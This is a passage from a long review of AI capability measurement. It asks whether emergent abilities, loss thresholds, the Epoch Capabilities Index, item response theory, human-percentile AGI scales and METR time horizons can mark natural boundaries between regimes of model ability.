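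The better evidence for sudden jumps is that some remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues found such jumps in modular arithmetic, French–English translation and a few other tasks. They also noted that a strict metric for final answers doesn't explain why intermediate steps improve beyond chance.

A jump in scores can matter even if the metric created it. Someone who uses a model for invoices needs the whole total to be right, so a rise from 3 to 60 per cent is a real and important change for them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the change is unpredictable, not the use of exact match. But where the jump appears depends on the length of the answer. A model that gets 95 per cent of tokens right will produce 60 per cent of 10-token answers correctly and only 8 per cent of 50-token answers. An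 evaluator could therefore move the boundary a long way just by asking for longer answers.

### Skills that depend on other skills

A similar effect occurs when a task combines several skills. Suppose processing an invoice requires a model to find figures in a table, convert percentages and add the results. If three successive models have a 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, they will process 13, 34 and 73 per cent of invoices correctly, even though no single skill has improved abruptly.

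The components can also improve at different times. A model that finds the figures 95 per cent of the time and converts percentages 90 per cent of the time, but adds correctly only 5 per cent of the time, will process about 4 per cent of invoices. A successor that adds correctly 80 per cent of the time but is otherwise unchanged will process about 68 per cent. The jump would surprise a developer who had tested only invoices, though testing addition separately could have shown how close the earlier model was. If many other jobs had been held back by the same weakness, as in the scenario that Krakovna and colleagues propose, their scores would rise too. That would be a much better reason to speak of a new regime than a jump on invoices alone.

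Averaging scores across a benchmark can also hide progress. Wu and Lo (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues review, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out in the overall score, which jumped once both turned upward. Separate curves fitted to the easy and hard questions predicted the jump better than a single S-shaped curve did. Wu and Lo's evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice tests.

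### Tipping points in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) responded to the dispute by comparing models by pre-training loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This avoids the problem that a small model trained on a lot of good data can outperform a larger one.

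"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 benchmarks roughly every 43 billion tokens. It also covers 28 smaller models trained from scratch. Models with the same loss got about the same scores regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. The other four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is about 11 per cent.

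Du and colleagues write performance as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η, and as zero otherwise, where zero is the level of random guessing and f increases as the loss falls. Performance can rise from η without a jump, and in their data it climbs gradually, so the important change is in the slope. A formula fitted on one side of η gives the wrong answer on the other, as with water flowing in a pipe, which makes this change in slope closer to a regime boundary than a jump in a score would be.

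The bend also remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and again using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75, which a model would get by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. A model can improve that much by assigning less probability to its wrong answers, without choosing the right answer more often.

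Du and colleagues' test of a continuous metric is a good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, but it covers only the two exam benchmarks. They did not run that test on GSM8K, where a harsh metric is a more plausible explanation for the jump because the problems take several steps and only an exact final answer counts. The shared threshold is also weaker evidence than it appears, since the four benchmarks are one kind of exam and one kind of mathematics problem, each in two languages.

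The 2.2 figure does not transfer to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. Even on the same text, models with equal loss may differ in ability. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training the open model Llama 2 7B on Basque, with one version trained only on Basque and another on a mix that included 20 per cent English. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version never made that gain, and it had quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

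This result makes the definition much less useful to an outside evaluator, who rarely knows what text a developer used. Berti and colleagues go further and say that it directly contradicts the loss account. That is a little strong, because Du and colleagues limited their claim to models trained on the same text.

Different abilities can also have different thresholds. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports an experiment with small models in which one skill in continuing remembered sequences appeared at a loss of just over 0.1 and another at about 0.065. These thresholds were close across model sizes, though in one version of the experiment the smallest model acquired the second skill at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Loss predicted each skill well, but the two skills had different boundaries even though they were closely related.

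### Same training, different outcomes

Most scaling curves include only one training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers repeat the run with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters: some models generalised well to the longer numbers and others failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. The same series of sizes could produce either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds.

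Pre-training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues next used two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of web news and MMLU questions. They trained 80 copies for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's runs. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and the other scored 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or better. The larger model consistently reached that score with only 10 per cent MMLU questions.

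The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answers. They tested this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model with 10 per cent MMLU questions, the test gave p < 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. A harsh metric therefore can't be the whole explanation. The distribution of the copies' training loss had only one peak and did not show the split, which is a problem for a definition based on loss.

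Guessing produces a score of 25 per cent on MMLU, so many of the successful copies had learned to give a valid answer and not much more. That is a difference in behaviour, but most people would hesitate to call it a new regime in knowledge or reasoning. Replacing two layers of a finished model is also a rough substitute for independent pre-training, and Zhao and colleagues have not shown that frontier models split in the same way.

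In their third experiment, they trained small models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In one setting, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent on such sentences. Greater size made the models more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, while some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

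These results make it hard to draw a single boundary by size. Suppose a training recipe produces a model with the ability 20 per cent of the time at a small size, 50 per cent at a medium size and 80 per cent at a large one. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 20 per cent chance of first seeing the ability in the small model, 40 per cent in the medium one and 32 per cent in the large one, and an 8 per cent chance of not seeing it at all. Laboratories using the same recipe could easily disagree about where the new regime begins, even if they all measured perfectly.

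Zhao and colleagues suggest separating the smallest size at which a model can learn a task from the size at which it usually does. For 40-digit addition, successful runs appeared suddenly when models of a fixed width went from two layers to three, but most runs failed until the models were larger. A cautious developer would care more about the smallest size if the ability is dangerous, since one successful run is enough to produce it, while the size at which models usually learn the task is more useful for building a product that has to work.

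There is also a theoretical reason to expect such minimums. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a certain number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The task is a good counterexample to the idea that scoring explains every missing ability, but a model might still earn increasing partial credit before it has enough layers to solve the task.

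### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Wei and colleagues described emergence as a phase transition, and many researchers have done the same. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in physics the term means an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. To identify one, physicists usually specify a control parameter they can vary, an order parameter that describes the state of the whole system, and a critical value at which the order parameter's behaviour changes.

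For iron, the control parameter can be temperature and the order parameter can be magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' magnetic moments line up. Above about 770 °C, iron is magnetised only in an applied magnetic field. Below that temperature, it can magnetise without one, and its magnetisation grows continuously from zero as it cools. A phase transition therefore doesn't require a jump in the order parameter. Du and colleagues propose a curve with much the same shape, in which performance stays at zero until the loss falls to η and then rises as the loss falls further.

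The comparison is weaker in other respects. Physicists can heat and cool the same piece of iron, but a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model are different systems, often with different training. Making a piece of hot iron bigger does not make it magnetic, because in physics the size of a system mainly affects how sharp a transition looks, and strictly, only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp one. Magnetisation also describes the whole piece of iron, whereas accuracy at three-digit addition describes one of the thousands of things a model can do.

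Some experiments have a better control parameter than model size. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. A model of a given size began to learn the biographies only when their proportion of the mix exceeded a critical value. Below that value, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of transition when they varied model size, and it remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

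One explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the overall loss most. While the biographies are rare, learning more of the web text reduces the loss more. Learning the biographies becomes the better use of capacity once they are common enough, or once the model is large enough that additional web text helps it less. This would give each body of knowledge its own sharp boundary, with rarer knowledge arriving later, rather than one boundary for everything.

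Compression allows an even closer comparison, because researchers can start from the same finished model each time. Ma and colleagues (2026), also in the survey by Berti and colleagues, gradually removed models' parameters or stored the parameters with fewer bits. Performance declined slowly and then collapsed, for example below three bits per parameter. The point of collapse depended on the model. At two bits, a 70-billion-parameter model kept 90 per cent of its MMLU accuracy, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost about a quarter of their accuracy.

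Many AI researchers use "phase transition" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on models' inner workings, applies the term to qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations without assuming that they are sudden or happen together. That convention is reasonable, but it means a reported phase transition need not have a critical value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes a stricter view. It warns that an S-shaped performance curve does not imply a physical kind of transition, and looks for continuous measurements inside the model instead.

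### Can one jump bound a broad regime?

In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues think some jumps are real, but conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They prefer evidence of an internal mechanism that explains the ability, and say nobody has looked for one for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

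Even if every reported jump were real, a jump on one task would be a poor boundary for a regime covering many. For GPT-3, Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 2.3 × 10²² operations and the four- and five-digit versions at 3.1 × 10²³, about 13 times as much. If the boundary moves that much for longer sums, there is little reason to expect the three-digit boundary to apply to law exams or computer security. Jumps can also depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues (2023), whom Berti and colleagues cite, tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that almost all the apparent emergent abilities disappeared when the prompt contained no worked examples.

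Sun and Wang (2025), as reported in the survey by Berti and colleagues, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12. Scores changed gradually with size, sometimes in waves, and sometimes fell among the largest models. This is good evidence against a single parameter count at which all models change sharply. It is weaker evidence against sharp changes within a model family, because averaging families that change at different sizes would produce a smooth curve.

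The bend that Du and colleagues found at a loss of 2.2 is the best candidate for a broader boundary, since it appeared on several benchmarks and in models of different sizes. Researchers could test it by choosing a new set of unrelated tasks in advance, training several models on the same text with different seeds, and checking whether scores on the tasks bend at the same loss under continuous metrics. If most did, a jump on one task would be a useful sign that scores on the others were about to change. The boundary would matter for safety only if it also predicted something like the point where human reviewers start to miss a model's mistakes, which none of these experiments measured.

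## Can many test scores be combined into one scale with natural divisions?

A jump on one test is weak evidence about a model's other abilities, so researchers have tried to place models on a single scale built from many tests. If models clustered on this scale, the gaps between clusters would be natural places for boundaries. An average of scores is a poor scale because different models often have scores from different tests, and some tests are harder than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts that psychologists had the same problem with people and developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test.

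### Separating ability from difficulty

In the common two-parameter version of item response theory, the probability that a model answers an item (one question) correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. (Jo and Wilson's version is the same curve, with a × b written as a single number.)

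Take two models, A with an ability of 0 and B with an ability of 2, and three items:

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 5% | 27% |

The medium item separates the models best because its difficulty lies between their abilities and its discrimination is high.

In practice, researchers know the models' answers and must estimate their abilities from them. Suppose a new model gets the easy and medium items right and the hard one wrong. If its ability were 0, the chance of that pattern would be 0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95, or about 8 per cent. If its ability were 2, it would be 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73, or about 61 per cent, so 2 is the better estimate. Software does this for all the models and items at once by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations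 that best fit the recorded answers.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Neither does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination. The spacing also depends on the assumed curve, since stretching the top half of the scale and bending the curve to match would give exactly the same predictions. The meaning of a wide gap between two groups of models would therefore depend on the choice of curve.

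### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

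They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 help compare the two models, which in turn helps compare benchmarks 1 and 3. The formula uses no release dates or training compute. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

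Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5 (90 per cent interval 159.3 to 165.8), followed by GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). The data do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out that month.

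The slopes help to explain why progress looks abrupt on some tests and gradual on others. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If the best models gained 14 points a year, that climb would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. The rise on ARC-AGI would be steep because of the puzzles, so someone who followed only that test might wrongly conclude that models had crossed a boundary at around 145.

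### Gaps or a continuum?

Epoch AI lists scores for more than 200 models, which can be sorted to look for gaps. Among models scoring 100 or more, the widest gap between neighbours is 2.2 points, between GPT-5.6 Terra (158.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). Their 90 per cent intervals overlap, so even this gap may not be real. There are bigger gaps at the bottom of the list, including one of 19 points between DeepSeek Coder 1.3B and Cerebras-GPT-13B. But only three models score below 87, and the estimates there are very uncertain. Cerebras-GPT-13B's interval, for example, runs from 68 to 91.

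On this evidence, the scale is continuous, so where to divide it is a choice. A line at 150 would put GPT-5 in a higher regime than Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.97. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models whose own results have stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.1 in the September data, so with a line at 153.5 it would have dropped into a lower regime even though the model had not changed.

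Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, overlap in score with models that answer directly, although the most obvious place to expect a gap is between these two groups. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scores 136.6, slightly below the 137.6 of GPT-4.5, which Epoch classes as non-reasoning.

However, regimes do not require gaps in the scores. An engineer who took readings at every Reynolds number from 1,000 to 4,000 would have no gap in the data, even though the water became turbulent partway through. A gap between models' scores might also only mean that no company had released a model of that strength. Identifying a boundary would require a generalisation that holds below a certain score and fails above it.

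Researchers could run this check on the relationship that Ho and colleagues found between their capability scores and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A straight line related the scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. This is weak evidence against a break in the range they covered, since a straight line can fit fairly well even when the slope changes. Researchers could do the same with a safety measure, such as the share of planted bugs that reviewers find in a model's code. If that share fell slowly up to an ECI of 155 and quickly after that, 155 would be a much better boundary than any gap in the list.

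### Faster progress within the same regime

The rate of improvement in scores has changed more clearly than their distribution. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

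This kind of speed-up is a change in how quickly companies produce better models, and they can move through a single regime quickly or slowly. Similarly, opening a pipe's valve twice as fast does not change the Reynolds number at which the flow turns turbulent. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, scores 126.9. They are on opposite sides of the April 2024 date, but their scores are no reason to put them in different regimes.

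A speed-up could still be a clue to a new regime if its cause also changed how models work. Epoch AI notes that the ECI's speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, and that growth in time horizons also sped up, by 40 per cent, in October 2024. But the first reasoning models in Epoch's data came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper looks for a single breakpoint, when real accelerations may be more continuous. The later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it compares their rates of progress but does not independently find when the pace changed.

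The size of the acceleration also depends on the spacing of the scale. If the scale were compressed above 130 and the curves adjusted to match, the model scores would fit just as well, but the acceleration would be smaller. The similar change in time horizons is useful because time horizons are measured in hours, which don't depend on this spacing.

### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. For example, several Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different skills.

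More recently, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. But Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra leads by 65 to 53 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and that Fable leads by 65 to 57 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Journal du Net warns that small differences may mean nothing because the two developers rarely run tests under identical conditions, though both of these differences are fairly large.

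Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI score and still be very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model built only to break into computers could be dangerous even if it scored below any general threshold.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the underlying factors behind test scores, to estimate how many numbers are needed to summarise a model's results. They analysed the scores of 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning.

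The three factors were related, and larger models tended to be better on all of them. But instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a difference that an average of the two would have hidden.

Burnell and colleagues had few models for a factor analysis, and the fit was somewhat poor by standard measures. A second method, better suited to small samples, also produced reasoning, comprehension and language-modelling factors. Naming the factors took some judgement. TruthfulQA, which they had labelled a test of knowledge, grouped with the reasoning tasks, while two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly connected to the reasoning factor. More importantly for defining regimes, this analysis groups tasks rather than models, so finding three abilities does not mean that there are three kinds of model.

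### Rating what each question demands

Latent factors also depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the questions before comparing them with a model's results. They wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover broad cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is (atypicality) and how much work it contains (volume). Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three examples per level.

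In one test question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a model has to understand that she falsely believes the marble is still there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Longer answers are harder to get entirely right, and the volume scale keeps this difficulty from being mistaken for a need for more advanced skill. The atypicality scale measures how unfamiliar a question is, because a model may have memorised the answers to familiar questions. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

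Rating the questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked its ratings against those of people. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each kind of demand, they plotted how a model's success changed as the level of that demand rose, and estimated an ability from the curve. The 18 estimates form the model's ability profile, which doesn't depend on how other models performed.

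Their simplest example uses four abilities. A model with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because it needs level 4 in the second ability and has only level 2. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't help. An average score can't support this kind of prediction. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, but nobody could tell from that score which AIME problems it was more likely to solve.

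To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They report that it predicted success on unseen questions better than assessors that worked directly from the text, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in its training. A useful definition of a regime needs to support this kind of prediction beyond the original measurements, although these predictions concern test questions and not safeguards.

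The wording of a rubric decides where level 3 ends and level 4 begins, so the levels are not natural divisions between models. They are more stable than cuts on the ECI, though, because adding a new model doesn't move them.

### Grouping models by their profiles

Uneven profiles make a single scale less useful, but researchers could group models by their profiles instead. A model with level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning has the same average as a model with the reverse, but different strengths. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning, learning and social understanding were stronger in models that wrote out long chains of thought. Large models that answer directly and small models that reason at length might therefore form separate groups.

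Many clustering programs will divide even an evenly spread set of points into as many groups as the user requests, so finding groups may not show that the divisions are natural. Fifteen models are also very few for 18 abilities. To be convincing, the groups would have to reappear with new models and when a few abilities are removed. They would also have to include models from several developers, since one company's models may resemble each other only because they share training data.

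Profiles can also reveal boundaries that do not show up as groups. For example, suppose an employer has 100 office jobs and a model has level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning. Thirty jobs need no more than level 2 in either ability, 60 need level 4 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, and 10 need level 5 knowledge and level 2 reasoning. If a model must meet both demands to do a job, this one can do 30. Raising its knowledge by one level would add 10 jobs, while raising its reasoning by one level instead would add 60, even though the average of the two abilities would rise by the same amount. Real success rates change more gradually, but an evaluator could still use the profile and the jobs' demands to anticipate a broad change. That change would mark a boundary for these 100 jobs, but the boundary might be different for another employer's jobs.

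## Can comparison with people supply the dividing lines?

Zhou and colleagues' levels don't change when a new model arrives, but somebody still had to decide where each level ends. Human ability might be a less arbitrary standard. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, argues that human abilities change little over time, so a scale based on them should stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. The main difficulty is deciding which people to compare a model with, and under what conditions.

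### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scheme is *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as versatile as a person. The scheme rates systems by how well they perform tasks, not how they do so, compared with adults who have the relevant skill. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th. The scheme also classes each system as narrow or general. The chess computer Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso, while the 2024 summary lists no general system at the Expert level or above.

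Comparing a model only with skilled adults, rather than with all adults, can lower its rating. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a model programs better than 95 of every 100 adults. It beats only half of the programmers, so it is rated Competent. To be rated Expert, it would have to beat nine in ten programmers, which means beating 99 of every 100 adults. If it were compared with all adults, it would be rated Expert for beating 95 of every 100 and Virtuoso for beating 99.

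The percentile cutoffs are round numbers, and a model need not change in any particular way when it passes the 90th percentile of programmers. Percentiles also give the same rating to any two models that outperform every human, even if people can follow the work of only one of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose critique appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to dividing systems into narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

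Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the single level and divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to a system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. Its three examples of possible results are falling below the median person on at least one faculty, beating the median on all ten, and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

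Most people in the sample would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. The real proportion is higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others. A system could therefore outperform most people at most things and still miss this standard because of one weak faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect such a weakness to show up in real work, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate this. The profiles they publish are of hypothetical systems.

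### Full human ability as the top of the scale

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) use nine five-level scales, for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence, and don't rank people. Level 1 covers things that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 a system can replicate every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably have most of the aspects that the OECD describes at that level.

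"Most" leaves some room for disagreement, since two systems at the same level may have different gaps. The ratings have a bigger limitation for defining regimes: they describe the best AI systems of every kind as of November 2024, from language models to robots. Placing one language model in a regime would mean applying the scales to it separately. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD has since matched the indicators to the requirements of occupations. If the gaps this comparison finds predicted where systems fail at work, that would be a good reason to take the levels seriously as boundaries.

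*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also puts human ability at the top of its scale, but specifies that the human is a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis of ability tests. Each domain contributes 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
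|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The only dividing line is at 100 per cent, and models with the same total below it can differ in important ways. One successor to GPT-5 could reach 67 per cent with full marks for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Another could reach the same total with full marks for working memory and auditory processing. Only the first would have something close to accumulation, one of Byrnes's three ingredients for open-ended progress.

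It is also doubtful that every well-educated adult would score 100 per cent, because the tasks include calculus and keeping a musical beat, and plenty of graduates can't do one or the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them, but it's possible that no single person has every ability on such a list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming its reference group precisely, but notes that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

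Hendrycks and colleagues say clearly that their score does not directly predict automation. This is a sensible limit on their claim, but it means that the line at 100 per cent has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond the measurements used to draw it.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people, instead of ranking models against people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster.

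METR paid skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Both h and β are fitted to the model's successes and failures. This is the curve from item response theory, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from timing people and not from the models' answers.

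On this original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. Those two values determine the rest of the curve (β is about 0.58 with natural logarithms):

| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
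| 16 hours | 33% |

If a regulator drew a line at one-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would be over it if the required success rate were 50 per cent, but well short of it if the rate were 80 per cent. Someone worried about a dangerous task that only has to succeed once might require only 10 per cent. The curve then gives a horizon of over 200 hours, which is far longer than any task in the suite, so the estimate is unreliable. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

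The gap between two models also depends on the success rate. METR's time horizons for GPT-5, posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) when they came out, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50 per cent, but only two minutes longer at 80 per cent, so someone who might put a boundary between the two models at the first rate would have little reason to at the second.

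Even at a fixed success rate, a time horizon does not separate tasks that a model can do from tasks that it can't. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of these outcomes depended on something other than task length.

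### Values since then, and an uneven ruler

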